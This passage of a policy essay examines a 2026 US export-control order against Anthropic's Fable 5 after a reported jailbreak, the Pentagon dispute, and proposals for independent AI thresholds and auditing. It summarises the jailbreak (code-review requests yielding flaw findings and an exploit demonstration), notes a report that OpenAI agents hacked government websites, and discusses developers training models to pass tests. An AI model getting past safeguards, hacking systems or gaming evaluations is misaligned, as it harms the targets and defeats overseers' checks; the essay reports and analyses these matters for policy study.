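The letter covered people in the United States because of the *deemed export* rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it, even if both people are in the United States. Anthropic needed a licence even for its own foreign staff. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies because of the rule's effect on American business.

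Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

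The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives the second ground some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner everywhere. It also questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Customers sent requests to Anthropic's servers and received answers, but not the models' weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it.

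According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department could in principle have classified the models on its control list. This would have been more open, because every developer would have learned what level of ability concerned the government, and officials would have had to either choose a description that covered rival models or explain why it didn't.

No court decided whether the letter was lawful. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

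### What the government said

Officials gave several reasons for the order. In the letter, Lutnick warned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had then acted reluctantly. Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

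These reasons are compatible, but the officials supplied no evidence for them. The government did not publish the letter or a technical assessment, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked for the tests behind his finding, the names of the people who had prepared them, and the results of any similar tests on other models.

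Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), when then asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. His reported answer leaves open whether CAISI had tested the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter.

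Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. State, Defense and Energy officials review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal agreement. His answer is more convincing for the military-intelligence regulation than for the section on emerging technologies. The four House members understood that section to require an interagency and public-notice process, and they had asked whether Commerce had followed it.

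### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic was preparing its share offering and had just lost its best product, so it had strong reasons to play down the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company said it had seen this reveal only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It added that no tester had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases.

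Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

That comparison shows that Amazon's examples were not especially dangerous, but it doesn't show what else the technique could have unlocked. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so the same technique might have given users access to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it did not. The company's safety filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a margin for error, and it believes the jailbreak only got around the filters for requests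 within that margin.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". She is a useful outside witness, although Anthropic gave her the report. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), by AI Village, a security group that helped draft the letter, argues that no model could meet a standard of perfect resistance to jailbreaks. The group relied on Anthropic's public statement to describe the jailbreak, so it may not have seen the evidence.

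Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, the case for an emergency ban is much weaker. But Anthropic is the source for this assessment, so a report from CAISI itself would be far better evidence.

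### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon, with which it had a $200 million contract. It was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the model be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

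On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label the government had never before given to an American business. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

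Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under one of them. That statute required a risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system, and in her view this did not describe a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her conclusion that officials wanted to make an example of the company.

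On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld Anthropic's other designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover honest and open restrictions. Anthropic has since challenged the ruling, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, but the designation remains in force.

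The government called Claude a security risk in March because Anthropic's restrictions might stop the military from using it, and in June because other people might get past those restrictions. Both worries can be sincere, but they show that officials were judging who controlled the model as well as what it could do.

### Three explanations

Officials may have acted quickly on a real security concern, pressured a company they were fighting, or believed Anthropic's own warnings about its models. These explanations can overlap, but they fit the facts differently.

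| Fact | Security concern | Pressure | Anthropic's warnings believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable 5's release | Fits well | Possible | Fits well |
| Officials reportedly did not object to the release beforehand | Hard to explain | Possible | Hard to explain |
| Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have received such a letter | Fits only if rivals' models were less dangerous | Fits well | Fits well |
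| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later | Fits well | Hard to explain | Fits partly |
| Lutnick lifted the controls while the Pentagon dispute continued | Fits well | Fits only if officials wanted something other than victory in that dispute | Possible |

Some evidence for a real security concern predates Amazon's call. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations that would get its restricted Mythos model, then added about 50 more after officials had approved the list. Officials suspected one addition, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Other news reports suggested this was SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when officials asked.

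This history helps explain why the United States took Mythos 5 away from vetted partners. The jailbreak showed a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but that is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with. Worry about who those partners were explains the restriction better, and it fits both Lutnick's language about diversion and his decision to restore Mythos 5 first to an approved list.

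The need for speed could also justify some of the order's breadth. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best argument for the government: a cautious official stops the export first and settles the technical merits later. But Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the order mainly extended the block to allies and foreigners living in the United States. Officials also seem to have had time for a fuller test, since Anthropic had told them several times about the planned release. One source close to the company claimed that the government had tested and approved Fable 5. The question would largely be settled in the government's favour if a CAISI or NSA assessment dated before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June showed that the jailbreak enabled hacking that rival models could not do.

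If the restrictions were meant to pressure Anthropic, the aim could have been to punish the company or to bargain with it. Punishment is plausible because Judge Lin found that the same administration had recently retaliated against Anthropic. But her ruling concerned the Pentagon's label, not the Commerce Department's letter, and it was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, that had raised the alarm. Anthropic also did not publicly give up its limits on surveillance and weapons to get the controls lifted. The best test would be messages between the Pentagon, the White House and Commerce from 11 and 12 June, particularly if they mentioned the contract dispute.

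The evidence for bargaining is stronger. To get its models back, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help its testers, and computing power for their research. Executive Order 14409 had made early access voluntary. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path. Even if officials were bargaining, they might have wanted that access for good security reasons. Anthropic had also worked with government testers for nearly two years, so the government may have gained less from these promises than it appears.

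The best explanation for why Anthropic's rivals were not restricted is that officials believed what Anthropic had said about its own models. In April the company had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and in June it described Fable 5 as a version that safeguards had made safe. Anyone who accepted both claims would treat a way around those safeguards as serious, even if the same trick worked on GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had not said that its safeguards were restraining an especially dangerous model. The official's remark about the bar Mythos had set follows almost the same reasoning.

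Officials who believed Anthropic's warnings should also have believed its statement that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. They had apparently not objected to the release on that basis. The Decoder thinks the order is more than a response to Anthropic's marketing and shows the government asserting control over AI. The file behind Lutnick's finding would show how much the warnings mattered by revealing whether officials relied mostly on Anthropic's judgement of its own product, in its system cards and blog posts, or made their own judgement from government tests.

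Judging by the public evidence, officials were most likely already worried about who could use Mythos, believed what Anthropic had said about the model's power, and treated Amazon's report as a reason to act at once. They then used the ban to bargain. A desire to punish Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute may have made them less patient, but nobody has produced direct evidence of it.

### The threat to do it again

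In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. Michael added that the executive branch has many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

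Michael recalled that Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. If those two hours ran from the refusal to the letter, Anthropic refused no earlier than about 3:20 p.m. on 12 June, nearly an hour after the deadline its own source described. Records of that day's calls would show how long the company had to respond and what officials told it.

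The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes the threat of export controls as aimed at companies that do not cooperate with the government. Lutnick gave a different formal reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A developer can't test whether an official will consider it cooperative the way it can test whether its model builds working exploits.

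The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects that there is no published threshold for when a company has failed to cooperate. It warns that a president could use the same power against a company whose models he considered "too woke". Cato goes too far in claiming that a company could not turn to the courts, since one of Anthropic's customers did sue. But the government lifted the controls a week later, before any judge had ruled on them.

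On the task force, Michael is responsible for the government's relations with AI companies and for how they report incidents. He would therefore help judge whether Anthropic was cooperating while serving in the department that is still fighting the company in court.

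## Can the classification be made independent of those who gain from it?

Emil Michael's two roles are an unusually visible conflict of interest, but similar conflicts exist throughout the system. Developers write thresholds for their own products, and the Commerce Department both licenses AI exports and promotes them. Most reform proposals would change who sets the threshold, what it measures, who checks it or how a company can challenge the result.

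### Thresholds set by several parties

One remedy is to make developers share responsibility for setting thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether they wanted this. The researchers work at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research institute) and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. A public consultation drew 45 participants.

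| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Leaving thresholds to companies alone scored lower than any other statement in the survey. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest score, 1.54.

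The survey records what these experts want but doesn't test whether panels work, and it had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea. Of the 379 invitations, 268 went to the OECD's own expert network, whose members already advise governments through a body with many parties and might favour another such body.

Respondents from the private sector were less keen on outside scrutiny. They gave a score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. The gap is consistent with self-interest, but only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, and not all of their employers build advanced models.

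A panel would stop a developer from unilaterally rewording a threshold just before its model arrives, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons. But the developer would still run most of the tests and know the model best. Some participants warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much, so a panel might rely on the company's experts.

Involving many people doesn't guarantee a broad list of harms. Discrimination was dropped from the European code's compulsory list even though independent experts chaired the drafting and many groups took part.

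### Limits on risk instead of capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests supplementing capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which limit how likely a given harm may be. For example, a system might not be allowed to raise the chance of criminals causing *X* amount of economic damage by more than *Y* percentage points. Other industries have similar limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

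Once a company has seen its results, it has a strong incentive to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Fixing the limit in advance prevents it from doing so. Limits for pathogens and cyberattacks can also be set in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which would show whether one is much laxer than the other.

However, Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to estimate low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 0.5 percentage points and that an attack takes five steps. Each step succeeds 30% of the time without the model and 40% with it. The model then raises the chance of a successful attack by

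0.40⁵ − 0.30⁵ ≈ 0.0078, or 0.78 percentage points

and fails. If the company's assessors put each step at 36% instead of 40%, the increase is only 0.36 points and the model passes. Outsiders would struggle to prove that 36% was wrong. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices left a wide range of possible effects.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outsiders and ask separate assessors about each step. In the example, an assessor who saw only one step wouldn't know whether an estimate of 36% or 40% would let the model pass. This works less well if the company chooses the assessors and can replace one whose estimates are high.

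They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not basing release decisions on risk estimates alone. The surveyed experts were similarly cautious, giving an average score of exactly 0 to using risk thresholds as a strict decision rule and 1.44 to the concern that companies might play down risks to stay below the thresholds.

Somebody also has to choose the limit and the harms it covers. Limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. An example definition from Koessler and colleagues would count harm by malicious users but not harm to workers displaced by AI. Companies could also argue that the baseline should include the dangerous models they expect rivals to release, which would create the same problem as OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals.

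### Definitions by effect

Gupta and Reddie argue that compute limits are unstable because there is no agreement on what harm they should prevent, so they propose a definition of AI weaponisation. It covers using an AI system intentionally to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and materially helping someone else to do so. It also covers a system's "objective immediate capability" to have these effects, so a system can qualify whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring model would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining to recognise military targets.

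They would apply the definition through "live" benchmarks, which testers run continuously:

1. Chip makers that want an export licence lend their hardware for testing, and owners of large proprietary datasets provide a representative sample.
2. Academics and other trusted researchers build the best systems they can with these resources.
3. Testers measure how well the systems perform dangerous tasks, for example how quickly they find and exploit a software flaw in a sealed environment.
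4. If a cluster of mid-range chips turns out to be enough for one of those tasks, the Commerce Department must update its thresholds.

Basing restrictions on test results would make it harder for officials to relax a chip limit for a trade deal, because they would have to explain why the results allowed it. It would also cover small, specialised systems that a compute limit misses.

The definition is too broad to settle many cases. Any good coding model can cause some digital harm, and better logistics software could give an army an advantage. Because the definition sets no minimum amount of harm, whoever designs the benchmarks would in practice decide which capabilities count as dangerous. Gupta and Reddie accept that developers could train their models to suit the tests, and that a testing regime could draw attention away from harms to civilians. To limit companies' influence, they want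 independent researchers and civil society to help govern the tests, and testers to publish how they built them.

CAISI, which would run the tests, is not independent of politicians. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, says senior officials fired a new head of the centre within days of hiring him. Ball adds that the other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos. Officials who can stop the tests can influence the classification without changing the definition.

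### Outside auditors

An auditor's independence depends on who picks it, pays it, can dismiss it and writes the criteria. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page document that leaves most of these powers with the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, outside assessment, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

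On 3 December the companies and the administration set dates. According to Reuters, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then too. The auditor may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, and no announced rule stops it from dismissing one that finds too much. The signatories also plan to develop the standards together. The auditor must assess whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from the conservative Western Journal, so a weak control that does what the company intended would pass. Reporting to a board committee gives the auditor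 some protection from managers, but directors also have a duty to the company's shareholders.

*Embedded evaluators* are outside testers who work inside a developer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see failed tests and internal disagreements that never reach a system card. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, as one group that could help vet Anthropic's practices.

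Conrad Stosz, the former CAISI head who criticised companies for wanting to choose their own evaluators, also objects to their setting the terms of the audits. In the Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, he called the meaning of "embedded" a little ambiguous and asked whether evaluators would get enough access without losing their independence. Stosz has an interest in the answer because he now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that has tested systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, so an evaluator with industry ties can still publish unwelcome findings. Evaluators might find it harder to publish them if the company could immediately end their access.

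State laws make auditing less dependent on developers' goodwill. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. California's auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a registry that can exclude unqualified auditors, but if developers choose from the registry, those auditors still compete for their business.

Ball's earlier proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, relies on this kind of competition. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which would be needed because the legal protection gives developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

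The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Lori Trahan is rewriting, dealt more directly with who writes the criteria. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, describes the July version. Large developers would have undergone annual audits of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also have had to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The Commerce Department would have licensed these organisations, and Congress's audit office would have checked every year that they were independent and that there were enough of them.

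*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies, rather than developers, define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, on the model of federal oversight of large banks. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the list of harms would hardly change.

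### Does it matter who pays?

Credit-rating agencies offer good evidence on this question. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors once paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors for corporate ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap in a 2012 study of bonds that both agencies had rated.

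While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't easily explain this, because it should have raised ratings at Moody's too, which hadn't changed how it charged. S&P's increase was concentrated among bonds for which it could expect larger fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy. Issuers who pay might also share more information, which could justify some higher ratings, but this concentration looks more like the result of a conflict of interest.

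AI auditors might face less discipline than rating agencies. Enough bonds default for investors to notice when an agency's ratings are too generous, but many years could pass before anyone finds out that an AI auditor underestimated the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced surprise checks of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

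The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much was due to the payment alone. Pollution readings are also easier for a second inspector to repeat than tests of whether a model helps with weapons. But the result is a strong reason to fund AI audits through a levy on developers and have someone other than the developers assign the auditors.

Independent classification would require enough auditors to choose from. The amuse on X newsletter warns that if only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would work like a ban. Established developers could survive the wait more easily than new ones, so a rule meant to reduce the industry's influence might protect its leaders.

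### Published reasons and a right of appeal

Better auditors would not stop an official from restricting a model by private letter, as happened to Anthropic in June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture. Critics would expect the industry to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system already lets "private, unvalidated corporate claims" determine public outcomes, which he calls the definition of capture.

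Rasser's claim goes too far by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody has shown that Amazon meant to shift policy in its own favour when it reported the jailbreak. But he is right that companies can influence decisions with or without an agency, and a formal process would at least leave a record of what they told officials.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, asks for published thresholds and time limits. She points out that the US government has long published figures such as encryption key lengths in its export rules while keeping its assessment methods secret. This is a precedent for publishing the federal threshold for cyber capability while keeping the tests secret.

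Requiring officials to publish their reasons for each refusal would also help other developers, who could learn what to fix and could object when a rival with the same problem got approval. Ball wrote in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval for a model as capable as Mythos.

The main drawback is delay. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. If an order had to wait for an appeal, a dangerous model could stay on the market for weeks. If the order took effect first, a company with a good case could lose weeks of sales.

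A time limit would reduce both drawbacks. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed emergency restrictions for an imminent catastrophic risk, with administrative review and limited judicial review. Such an order could be designed to take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the agency persuaded an independent reviewer with a security clearance to extend it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend or drop its controls on Fable 5 by 26 June, four days before it lifted them.

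Secrecy is easier to accommodate than speed. The agency could give its full reasons to the developer and the reviewer immediately, then publish them once the developer had fixed the flaw. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer in the meantime, and some evidence from spies might never become public.

An appeal does little to reduce officials' fear of being blamed for missing an attack. The president might also appoint the agency's head. Large companies can afford more appeals than small ones.

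The table compares the proposals by the incentives they would change. It has two rows for auditors because the evidence from bonds and pollution suggests that it matters who hires them.

| Proposal | Developer's incentive to weaken the threshold | Developer's incentive to understate the danger | Officials' incentive to favour trade or politics | Could it add harms such as discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
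| Panels set thresholds | Much less scope | Remains | Less scope | Yes, if the panel wants to |
| Risk thresholds | Less scope once the limit is fixed | Grows, because a low estimate permits release | Less scope if the limit is public | Yes, if someone can measure them |
| Definition by effect, with live tests | Less scope | Less scope, because outsiders run the tests | Remains in the choice and funding of tests | Unlikely, because it concerns weapons |
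| Auditor hired by the developer | Remains if the developer writes the criteria | Slightly less scope | Remains | Only if the criteria include them |
| Auditor assigned and paid from a pool | Remains if the developer writes the criteria | Much less scope | Remains, especially if officials run the pool | Only if the criteria include them |
| Statute with published reasons and appeals | Less scope if the law sets the threshold | Remains unless the agency does its own tests | Much less scope | Only if legislators include them |
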